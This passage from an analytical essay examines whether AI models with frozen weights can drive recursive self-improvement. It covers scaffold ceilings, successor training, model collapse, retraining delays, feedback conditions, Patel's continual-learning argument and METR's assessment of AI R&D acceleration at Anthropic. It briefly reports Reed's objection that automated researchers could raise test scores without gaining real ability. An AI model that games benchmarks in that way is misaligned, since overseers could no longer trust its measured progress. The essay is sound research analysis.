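The derivation is sound, but its application to AI agents rests on two assumptions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state but do not prove. One is that rewriting the scaffold can expand what a frozen model can achieve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 percent makes this plausible, but a better scaffold may only find sooner the solutions that the old one would have found with many more attempts.

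The other assumption is that $V^*(W)$ exists. This is trivially true if the score has a maximum, since no agent can exceed it, whether or not its weights change. The argument matters only if $V^*(W)$ is well below that maximum, and nobody can measure $V^*(W)$. An agent that has stopped improving may have reached $V^*(W)$, or it may not have found the right tool yet.

STOP's results with weaker models don't settle this either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Hui Xue and Fan Yang, in which a model designed its own improvement process as it worked. That process did better than prescribed procedures with a strong model but worse with a medium one. Both results could mean that the weights limit how far a system can improve, or that good scaffolds exist for weaker models but those models are bad at finding them.

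A bounded score can also make steady progress look like stagnation. If an agent cuts its error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, its score rises by 0.09 and then by only 0.009, although each step cuts errors tenfold. For recursive self-improvement, the second step may matter as much as the first.

Open-ended research may not have a maximum score, in which case the proof doesn't apply. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect progress to level off, because agents overfit to fixed tests, run out of easy gains and exploit errors in the scoring, but they argue for this without proving it. They also say that an agent avoids levelling off only if its gains stay above some fixed size. That condition is too strict for an unbounded score, because gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero, yet their sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

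If the definition of a scaffold includes software that can train another model, the first model's weights no longer limit the whole system. The ceiling argument is therefore a problem for the memory claim but not for the successor claim.

### Levelling off in practice

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how much an agent with a fixed scaffold gains from revising its own work. They gave it four rounds on each of 55 real software problems, using two Claude models, three kinds of feedback and five runs of each combination. Their first scoring program rejected 23 of 50 solutions known to be correct, so they fixed the main errors and chose a new set of problems before running the experiment.

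With the stronger model, Sonnet, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. With the weaker model, Haiku, it rose by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. The gains shrank as predicted, but they would probably have shrunk in a similar way without any ceiling, because the agent stopped working on a problem once it had solved it. Solved problems then counted as zero gain in later rounds, and the remaining problems were harder.

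They also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of changed code fell as the session went on. Each commit changed roughly 77 percent as much code as the one before. But the figure was 86 percent, a similar decline, in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People learn while they work, so such a decline isn't evidence of frozen weights. It may only mean that programmers make the big changes first and then tidy up. The amount of changed code also doesn't measure quality.

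To find out what causes the levelling off, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that they have not run. The model would stay the same while its scaffold improved in four steps:

- The agent has no tools.
- It can run tests.
- It can also search the code.
- It can also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every version would work on the same problems for the same number of rounds, even after solving them. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of problems that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. This share roughly measures what the agent can solve at all, so whether it rises from step to step would indicate whether the scaffolds tested extend what the model can do. Only the agent that writes its own tools should be able to raise its limit during a run. The experiment would not measure $V^*(W)$, because an untried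 scaffold might do better.

### Does the improver learn from its own repairs?

A rising score doesn't show whether an improver has become better at its job. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for robots in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. Suppose a robot arm keeps missing the same grasp, and an improver revises how the robot learns. In doing so, the improver may find out why certain repairs work. Luo and colleagues call the process recursive only if this knowledge makes the improver's next revision better and the improver then uses what it has gained to help improve itself. They propose a controlled two-round experiment to test for this.

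A frozen-knowledge control is one way to test whether the knowledge an improver gains in its first round matters. After that round, the experimenters make two copies of the improver and give both the same robot, current learning procedure, new fault and number of trials. One copy can use what it learned in the first round, while the other has only the knowledge it had before. Any consistent difference between their revisions must then come from the acquired knowledge.

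Suppose the first round raises the robot's success rate from 60 to 75 percent. In the second round, the copy with the new knowledge raises it to 85 percent and the other copy to 84. Nine of the ten points gained in the second round would then have come without the new knowledge, because both copies inherited a better robot and a better procedure. Without the control, the whole gain might be taken as proof that the improver had learned a lot. Bai and colleagues found that most of the benefit of revision came from inheriting the old program, which suggests that this mistake is a real danger.

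Both copies can run on the same frozen model, with the acquired knowledge in a file that only one of them has. If the copy with the file does clearly better, that would show that a written record can make an improver better without changing its weights. Testing whether the improver can also improve itself is harder, because the copies must revise the improver and the experimenters must compare what the revised versions achieve. Luo and colleagues found some robot studies in which the improver gained knowledge or tools, but none that isolated a gain from recursion.

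## Passing discoveries on by training a successor

An agent built on a frozen model can pass on its discoveries through the training of a successor as well as through notes. Suppose it spends six months looking for better ways to train language models, and its developer then trains a new model with the methods it found, partly on records of its work. If the new model is a better researcher, it can do the same for the model after it. This is the main reply to the weight-update claim, because no model's weights have to change while it is in use.

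### What a successor can inherit

The old model's work can affect its successor in several ways, and each can lose something.

| What the old model leaves | How it affects the successor | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Code, such as faster kernels or data filters | Makes training cheaper or the training text better | Gains that depend on one chip or one model design |
| Architectures | Determine what the new network can learn easily | Advantages that appear only in small test models |
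| Training data that it wrote or selected | Changes the successor's weights directly | Rare cases that the old model seldom produced |
| Reasoning traces (records of written working) | Train the successor in ways of solving problems | Whatever influenced an answer without appearing in the text |
| Written findings | The successor can train on them or read them in its context window | Failed attempts and reasons that nobody wrote down |

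When a discovery is code or an architecture, using it improves the successor's training but doesn't teach the successor about it. For example, training a Gemini model with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel didn't teach the model to write fast kernels. Recursive gain in Sunehag's sense may depend on whether the successor also learns how the last improvement was made. To teach it this, the developer has to train it on the transcripts or give it the notes.

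A finding that appears once among trillions of training tokens will probably have little effect on the weights. Developers can address this by having a model restate the finding in many forms, much as Yang did with a small collection of documents. Other losses are harder to fix. For instance, customers may not allow training on their records, and the lessons from failed attempts are lost if the scaffold didn't save those attempts.

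*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes such losses in its condition for self-amplifying progress. Write $a$ for how strongly a small improvement in AI would raise later research productivity if all of it got through, $\chi$ for the share that survives testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ for how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains then grow from one development cycle to the next if

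$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1.$$

If $a/\sigma$ is 1.5, for example, a laboratory that passes on 80 percent of its gains has $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$, and one that passes on 60 percent has $\mathcal{R} = 0.9$. Nobody has measured these quantities. The share $\chi$ depends on more than how autonomous the models are. A laboratory where people quickly test and adopt the models' results could pass on a larger share than a fully automated one whose results often fail in testing.

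### Why the old model's ceiling does not bind the new one

The ceiling that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume applies to one set of weights, and a successor has different weights. The successor can benefit from a weaker model's work because the developer can train it on only the old model's rare successes.

Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the old model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. A program checks every attempt, and the developer trains a successor on the correct ones. If the successor gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the proof about once in nine attempts. For a proof with thirty such steps, the old model would need about a billion attempts, while the successor would need about 800. The successor can therefore find proofs that its predecessor could not find in practice, and the developer can use these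 to train the next model.

The improvement from 50 to 80 percent is the doubtful part. When Li and colleagues trained their elementary-school model further by reinforcement learning, it made only modest progress on more advanced problems. But Wang and colleagues' circle-packing model, once trained and frozen again, improved programs faster on problems it hadn't trained on. Training on successes seems to help most when the model already has the necessary skills but uses them unreliably.

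A line of successors levels off only if the ceilings of later models level off too. This may well happen within any one approach to AI. In the simplest version of *Recursive Criticality*'s model, $\sigma$ grows without limit as research nears exhausting an approach, so $\mathcal{R}$ eventually falls below 1 no matter how strong the feedback was before. A new architecture can then allow further progress, and a frozen model could in principle discover that architecture.

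### Can models train new concepts into themselves?

Byrnes doubts that this could work without people, because he believes no closed system of language models can form useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. One method he rejects is open-ended self-distillation. In self-distillation, a model works out an answer with the help of notes or long reasoning, and its developer then trains it to give the same answer without them. Byrnes grants that this would count as real continual learning, since it changes weights, but he doesn't expect it to work on language models.

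He didn't argue for this at length, but his views on context windows suggest a reason. He thinks a model can use a concept fluently only if its training data used the concept properly many times. In a closed system, only the models can write that data. If a model can't use a concept fluently from its notes, much of what it writes will misuse the concept, and training on that text will teach the misuse. In that case, retraining could help models master the concepts people give them, but successive models would never get beyond those concepts on their own. This is the strongest objection to the successor claim because it applies no matter how often the developer retrains.

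However, the model needs to use a new concept properly only occasionally, provided the system has a way to recognise when it has. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can do much of this by rejecting invalid proofs, so the developer trains the next model only on valid ones. In the same discussion, another participant mentioned a new system for mathematics that relied on Lean to judge a language model's proofs. The participant took its success as a sign that a closed process could work, but admitted that it probably hadn't produced new concepts.

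Byrnes answered that people did mathematics long before proof assistants existed, which counts against the idea that such a system learns as mathematicians do. But recursive self-improvement doesn't have to resemble human research, so the system can use a checker in fields where one exists.

The greater difficulty is that Lean can check whether a theorem is correct, but not whether its ideas are worth having. A model could define a "heavy" number as one whose digits add up to 17 and prove many correct but pointless theorems about heavy numbers. Eigenvectors are a good concept because they make many other problems easier. A program could partly measure this, for example by counting the lines of proof a definition saves. A definition that takes 20 lines and shortens 50 existing proofs by three lines each saves 130 lines overall. But this measure would undervalue a concept whose main uses are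 in mathematics that nobody has done yet.

AI research is also less closed than the system Byrnes describes. Every training run is an experiment, and if the old model's theory of training is wrong, the new model will come out worse than predicted. Engineers choose many of the problems, and users bring new ones. So the objection is most serious for recursive self-improvement without people, and then mainly for ideas that experiments can't quickly confirm. The objection doesn't show that weights must change during use, because if models can't produce good training data for a new concept, updating their weights on that data sooner won't help.

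### When training on a model's own output makes it worse

Even without new concepts, a line of models can deteriorate if each one trains only on text that the previous one wrote. Researchers call this model collapse. One cause is chance. Suppose a useful but unusual technique appears in one of every 1,000 documents that a model writes, and the developer trains a successor on 1,000 of its documents. The probability that none of them contains the technique is

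$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A successor that never encounters a technique in its training text can't pass it on. If each model uses a rare technique as often as its training text did, the technique has only about a one in six chance of surviving ten generations. Common techniques survive, so the models' work gradually becomes more uniform. Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the original documents in every training set.

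The other cause is error. If a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly, training the successor on all its answers does not favor the correct ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones would accept 300 correct and 70 wrong answers out of 1,000, so 81 percent of the new training data would be correct. On harder questions, where the model is right only 1 percent of the time, the same checker would accept 10 correct answers and 99 wrong ones. A checker can be good enough for training on moderately hard problems and still fail on problems at the limit of the model's ability, where new discoveries are most likely.

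A perfect checker can also make the data too uniform. An easy problem may yield hundreds of correct solutions and a hard one only one, so a model trained on all of them would mostly practise what it can already do. Developers can limit how many solutions they keep per problem or give hard problems more weight. With measures like these, training on a model's own output can produce a better successor, but without a reliable source of correction, the successor tends to keep the model's errors and lose its rarer abilities.

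### How much retraining slows progress

Even if successors can inherit what matters, training them takes time. Tom Davidson examined the consequences in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without more chips. Davidson assumed that AI systems had fully automated AI research and asked whether having to train each new generation would stop the acceleration or only slow it.

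He started from a standard growth model, in which better software makes AI researchers more productive while further improvements get harder to find. He estimated very roughly that software would have to double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or more than ten. With retraining, each round of progress consists of improving the software and training a model with it. Both steps have to take half as long for the overall pace to double.

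The five doublings are enough for the first step. For the second, one more doubling of training efficiency lets the developer train an equally good model with half the computation, in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with each doubling of software, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed from one to two, a much larger delay.

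Davidson also simulated the process, starting at full automation, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one version, the AI company used all its computing power for research, and every improvement took effect at once. In the other, half the computing power went into training. The table gives the months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. Real progress would reach some limit first, so these times are useful only for comparing the versions.

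| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining made the process take about three times as long when the first run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long when it lasted 30 days. These delays are much larger than the 20 percent estimate because the simulation begins with long training runs and very fast research. After 60 days, the model with a 100-day first run has only 1.6 times as much effective training (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) as at the start. The 20 percent estimate assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along, so retraining adds the most delay if full automation comes suddenly.

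The simulation probably understates the delay from training separate successors. It assumes that the company keeps adding to one long training run and that the AI researchers become more productive as the training accumulates, whereas a real successor is of little use until its own run is finished. Ege Erdil built another version in which every model is trained from scratch.

Some of Davidson's other simplifications exaggerate the delay. His five-to-six calculation assumes that research stops during training, but in practice the two overlap. He also left out improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch, such as more efficient ways to run the current one. He thinks these could allow a very fast explosion anyway. Without them, he considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter.

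Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, later ran many simulations with different assumptions. In 56 percent of runs without a separate allowance for retraining, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year. The figure was 57 percent when they required training time to halve each time the pace of progress doubled. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence that retraining hardly matters, because the estimate of the initial speed already included training time. Their median settings also imply that software must double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling makes little difference. Elsewhere the paper puts this number at roughly 5, which would make the effect larger.

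### What would keep training runs long

Much of this depends on how far training runs can shrink. Suppose the first takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is

$$100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + \dots = 200 \text{ days},$$

however many runs there are. If every run takes 100 days, the tenth model is ready after 1,000 days, and new models never arrive any faster. Real runs can't shrink for ever, of course. If no run can be shorter than ten days, the first four models take 188 days, and after that a new one arrives every ten days.

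Fixed runs still allow rapid growth, because each successor can be a larger improvement than the last. *Recursive Criticality* calculates that if a gain takes time $\tau$ to return through a successor, the growth rate can't exceed $(\ln \mathcal{R})/\tau$, however fast the research between successors becomes. With $\mathcal{R} = 2$ and $\tau = 100$ days, gains double every 100 days at best. Faster growth requires a shorter $\tau$ or a higher $\mathcal{R}$.

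Shorter runs also use up efficiency gains that could have gone into better models. On the same chips, a run half as long needs methods twice as efficient to produce an equally good model. To double the effective training as well, the methods must become four times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency currently triples every year, and at that rate a fourfold improvement takes 15 months. So a series of runs, each half as long as the last, is possible only if AI has already made research much faster.

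So far, training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that those of leading language models grew by about 1.4 times a year from 2020, based on 38 models. This is weaker evidence against Davidson than it looks, because the best length depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a run has to end on a certain date. If it starts earlier, it gets more computing time, but it has to use older methods and chips. When methods and chips together improve at a rate $g$, the result of a run of length $L$ is proportional to

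$$L e^{-gL},$$

which is largest when $L = 1/g$. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, the best length is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. If the logarithmic growth rate of methods were ten times higher, it would be about a month. A developer whose research sped up would therefore have good reason to shorten its runs.

Davidson assumes that training can be spread over enough chips at once, and warns that retraining could otherwise cause much longer delays. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that some computations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a developer do more runs at the same time, but shortening a single run requires something like faster chips.

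For example, suppose that in a 100-day run the chips spend 50 days calculating and 50 days waiting for data from one another. If better methods halve the calculating time but not the waiting, the run takes 75 days. Another halving brings it to 62.5 days, but further halvings can't bring it below 50. Safety tests and human review could set a similar minimum, since they don't get faster just because training does.

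A less obvious problem is that some improvements work well only in large training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with two simple models. Write $A$ for the efficiency of the training methods and $T$ for the computation used in training. If capability is $A \times T$, a developer can double $A$, halve $T$ and get an equally good model. In their extreme alternative, capability is

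$$\min(A, T) \times T.$$

With $A$ and $T$ both at 100, this gives 10,000. With $A$ at 200 and $T$ at 50, it gives 2,500, so the shorter run produces a much worse model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large runs. But they suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that favour large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed number of chips, those researchers might have found other methods.

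### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Fast retraining accelerates progress only if each successor helps enough with the next one. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour and chips. Their condition uses elasticities. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ changes when $X$ rises by 1 percent. Write $C$ for AI capabilities and $\dot A$ for the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

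$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term describes how past progress affects further progress without help from AI. In traditional industries it is well below 1, because improvements get harder to find. The product describes the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make models more capable and those models help find better algorithms. If the first term is 0.4 and the product is 0.5, algorithms keep improving but their growth rate falls. If the product rises to 0.7, the growth rate increases as algorithms improve.

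The condition doesn't require any AI system to learn during use, since better algorithms can raise capabilities through retraining. But in this model capabilities respond to better algorithms immediately, which leaves out the time that retraining takes. The model can therefore indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how much retraining would delay it, which is the subject of Davidson's analysis.

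To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and they estimate from past models that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of training computation adds about 6.5 points to the index. With these figures, the condition is met if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

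For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. If those 16 points account for the whole increase, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since $1.09^{16}$ is roughly 4. This is below 15 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

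The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. One of the estimates the paper lists has efficiency growing tenfold a year when all stages of development count. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent would exceed it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

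The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this second feedback loop. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. This economic loop could therefore matter even if algorithms alone didn't sustain the acceleration, but chips and data centres take time to build.

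Feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. If training has two necessary parts and AI makes only one cheaper, the other eventually accounts for nearly all of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will probably help more with work whose results take few resources to check, such as kernels, than with work whose results take many, such as new architectures.

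They also consider it plausible that AI research agents will improve at measurable tasks long before making major breakthroughs in learning itself. But they mention that a system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and lets a model update its weights during deployment. In that case, recursive self-improvement would have begun with a series of frozen models, which invented learning during operation without using it themselves.

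## Whether a researcher that cannot learn on the job can automate AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds it very hard to believe that frozen models could invent learning during operation. His argument grew out of his own work with language models. In June 2025 he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools with them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays (Patel, 2025). He rated the models' work five out of ten, and it did not get better with practice, but his human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked.

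Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. A student makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel admits that models adapt within a session. When he rewrote their bad paragraphs in an essay, their later suggestions improved, but what they had learned about his style was lost when the session ended.

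In December Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, applied the point to AI research. Some people who expect rapid progress had told him that poor learning hardly matters, because a million copies of an automated researcher will work out how to fix it. He called this "super implausible". Put together, the two essays contain the following argument:

1. Skilled work depends on context and judgement that people gain by doing the work.
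2. Frozen models don't gain these by working, and written instructions are a poor substitute.
3. So frozen models can't fully take over most skilled jobs.
4. Finding an algorithm that learns as people do is exceptionally hard, and people have been trying for most of a century.
5. So automated researchers that lack a child's ability to learn are very unlikely to find it.

One can accept the first three steps, which are about jobs in general, without accepting the last. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt comes close to doing so in a reply that Zvi reprints in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He too doubts that models could take over most office work without further progress, but he expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can match the best people at learning on the job from few examples.

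As indirect evidence, Patel also notes that AI companies pay for exercises that train models to browse the web and use spreadsheets, skills an automated AI researcher would hardly need. He infers that the companies expect models to keep learning poorly on the job. But the companies also need revenue, and a model that can use a spreadsheet when first deployed earns money whether or not AI research is automated.

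### How AI research differs from other jobs

Patel heard a biologist say that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks the reply misses the point, because it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task.

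Training models specifically for AI research might well be worthwhile, because the work goes on inside a few companies that own the records of it and can train models on them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that if a model is weak at some research task, its developer can study the failure where it happens and then produce demonstrations, tests and practice tasks. Every copy of the next model, trained on this material, then has the skill.

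Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning could do the same for a model, although models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each case. He considers both differences of degree. Suppose a person masters a task in 10 attempts and a model needs 10,000. A podcaster can't supply 10,000 attempts, but a developer can collect them in a day by running 1,000 copies of the model that each make ten attempts, and can then train a successor on them. This works for debugging but not for deciding how to set up a very large training run, because a company carries out only a few of those a year.

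AI research may also require few concepts absent from models' training data, as one of Byrnes's critics suspected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes a similar view. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

Forethought thinks this advantage will run out. Models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it, and much less from the original paper. When models invent something comparable, they won't have that much text to learn from, and a handful of AI-written papers won't make up for it. Models could then match people on existing methods but fall behind on the ones models invent. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. Developers can address this by having models write a large and varied set of examples, or by finding ways for models to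 learn from fewer examples.

Forethought thinks data problems slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they delay each new paradigm by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still comes faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. But the proportional delay could grow as methods move further from anything people have written about. And if Byrnes is right, models couldn't write good examples of a really new concept.

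Patel and Forethought disagree less than they seem to, since Forethought is optimistic mainly about the period after AI matches human researchers. For the period before that, it grants that little training data demonstrates research taste, the judgement of which problems and results are worth pursuing, and that such gaps could significantly delay the automation of AI research. This is close to what follows from Patel's first two steps.

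### Whether an inventor needs the ability it invents

Inventors generally don't need to have the abilities they give their inventions, although Patel's last step is appealing partly because of the comparison with children. Aircraft engineers can't fly unaided, and programmers have written chess engines that beat them easily. Evolution produced human learning through variation and selection, without any understanding of the result. But genes preserved what worked, so evolution isn't an example of progress without a lasting record.

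Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a learning algorithm from Google DeepMind, can master both games. The automated researcher would be a trained network with all the weaknesses of one, but it has to produce an algorithm, which it can write, run and test like any other program.

Patel could reply that the inventor needs to learn a great deal during the research, even if that learning need not be human-like. Someone who has watched two hundred ideas fail over a year has a sense of what to try next. This is a better argument, but it no longer depends on what the researcher is trying to invent, and would apply equally to a year spent designing a new chip. It holds only if notes, code and successors cannot carry enough of that experience.

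Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Patel mainly about timing. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person. Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028. He expected AI to write code better than any person by early 2028. He thought this was roughly as hard as doing a small business's taxes from start to finish, which Patel gave AI even odds of doing by 2028. Kokotajlo argued that these AI coders would then speed up algorithmic research so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. The two therefore differed over how much coders that don't learn on the job can speed up research.

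In Kokotajlo's scenario, human-like learning develops gradually. Developers fine-tune the model on new data every week, then every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work, until better methods replace this makeshift one. Patel also expects gradual progress, with early versions of this kind of learning first and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later.

His remark about most of a century of failed attempts is now somewhat less persuasive. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A long record of human failure is evidently a poor guide to what a model can do with a person's help. However, Lean can be used to check whether a proof is correct, and no comparable tool exists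 for checking whether an algorithm learns as people do.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, bases an objection on this lack of a check. He argues that automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell which of two continual-learning algorithms was better, because they would have no varied set of real problems to try them on. They would end up raising test scores instead of ability. He cites the finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Forethought's answer is to develop algorithms on coding and mathematics, test them on unrelated digital work such as accounting software and old government computer systems, and keep those that also work there.

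Reed is arguing against superintelligence in every field, and his objection to that is serious. But recursive self-improvement could start with an algorithm that learns only AI research well, and an AI company has plenty of real AI research to test it on. Time may be a bigger obstacle. If an agent does 200 tasks that each take an hour and build on the last, a developer has to wait 200 hours to find out whether it improves, and extra computers can't shorten the wait. Quick feedback is supposed to be one of the advantages of AI research, but developers get the least of it when they test the ability to learn on the job, which models lack.

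### Longer contexts in place of learning

A long enough context window might replace learning on the job. Dario Amodei took this position on Patel's podcast in February 2026, and Nathan Lambert took a related one in his newsletter, Interconnects. A reader of Lambert's reply to Patel pointed out that Lambert and Patel were partly talking about different things. Patel meant changes to the weights, while what Lambert called memory was closer to in-context learning.

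*The huge potential implications of long context inference*, by Epoch AI, suggests that very long contexts could let models learn continually and gain the research intuitions they lack. It estimates that context lengths grow 30-fold a year. An agent working at 100 tokens a second fills a million-token window in under three hours. A window 30 times as long would hold about ten eight-hour days of work, and another 30-fold increase would cover more than a working year. But that pace doesn't seem to have lasted, since Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro already took about two million tokens. Epoch AI also warns that training on longer tasks slows each round of research, and that very long contexts will be slow and expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

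Zvi's reply to Patel is more practical. Patel could begin each session with his earlier corrections, so that the model has a feel for his style from the start. He can also restart the same model from exactly the same state as often as he likes, which the saxophone teacher cannot do with a student. And when a model undoes a hard-won optimisation because a summary left out the reason for it, the programmer may be able to prevent this by explaining the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do for each other.

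Patel expects text summaries of experience to be brittle outside software engineering, which he describes as very text-based. Much of AI research is software engineering, so by his account written records should work better there than in most jobs. They would help less with deciding what to try, which is the part Forethought worries about.

### Research at Anthropic

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and doesn't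 represent a speedup of real training.

The improvement came from new models, whose weights stayed fixed while they worked on the task, as the successor claim predicts. But the task hardly tests Patel's argument, since someone else has set the goal and the model can time every attempt within a single session.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion to be better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

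The models won only about 20 percent of the time on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong. Both sets are biased, the first against the researchers and the second in their favour, so neither can show who has better judgement overall. The second result could reflect the models' lack of learning on the job, because a researcher who has spent months on a project knows things that aren't in the session's text. It could also reflect how the moments were selected, because strong steps are hard to improve on.

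In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" 26 percent of the company's model research and development. According to the Associated Press, "leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the tasks and completed none of them autonomously.

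Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress by then. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimates that progress at Anthropic now runs at about twice its earlier pace. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's qualifications that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks and that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's internal capability index, the rate of progress since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95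 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks as more data came in.

It is harder to say how much of this acceleration is due to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers think the use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

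Even if METR is right about the cause, frozen models have so far sped up research without automating it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup comes mainly from AI assistance and much less from work that AI does alone. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. People still do the learning on the job. A researcher remembers last month's failures and puts what matters into today's prompt. Patel's argument is about what would happen without that researcher, so a doubled pace doesn't refute it.

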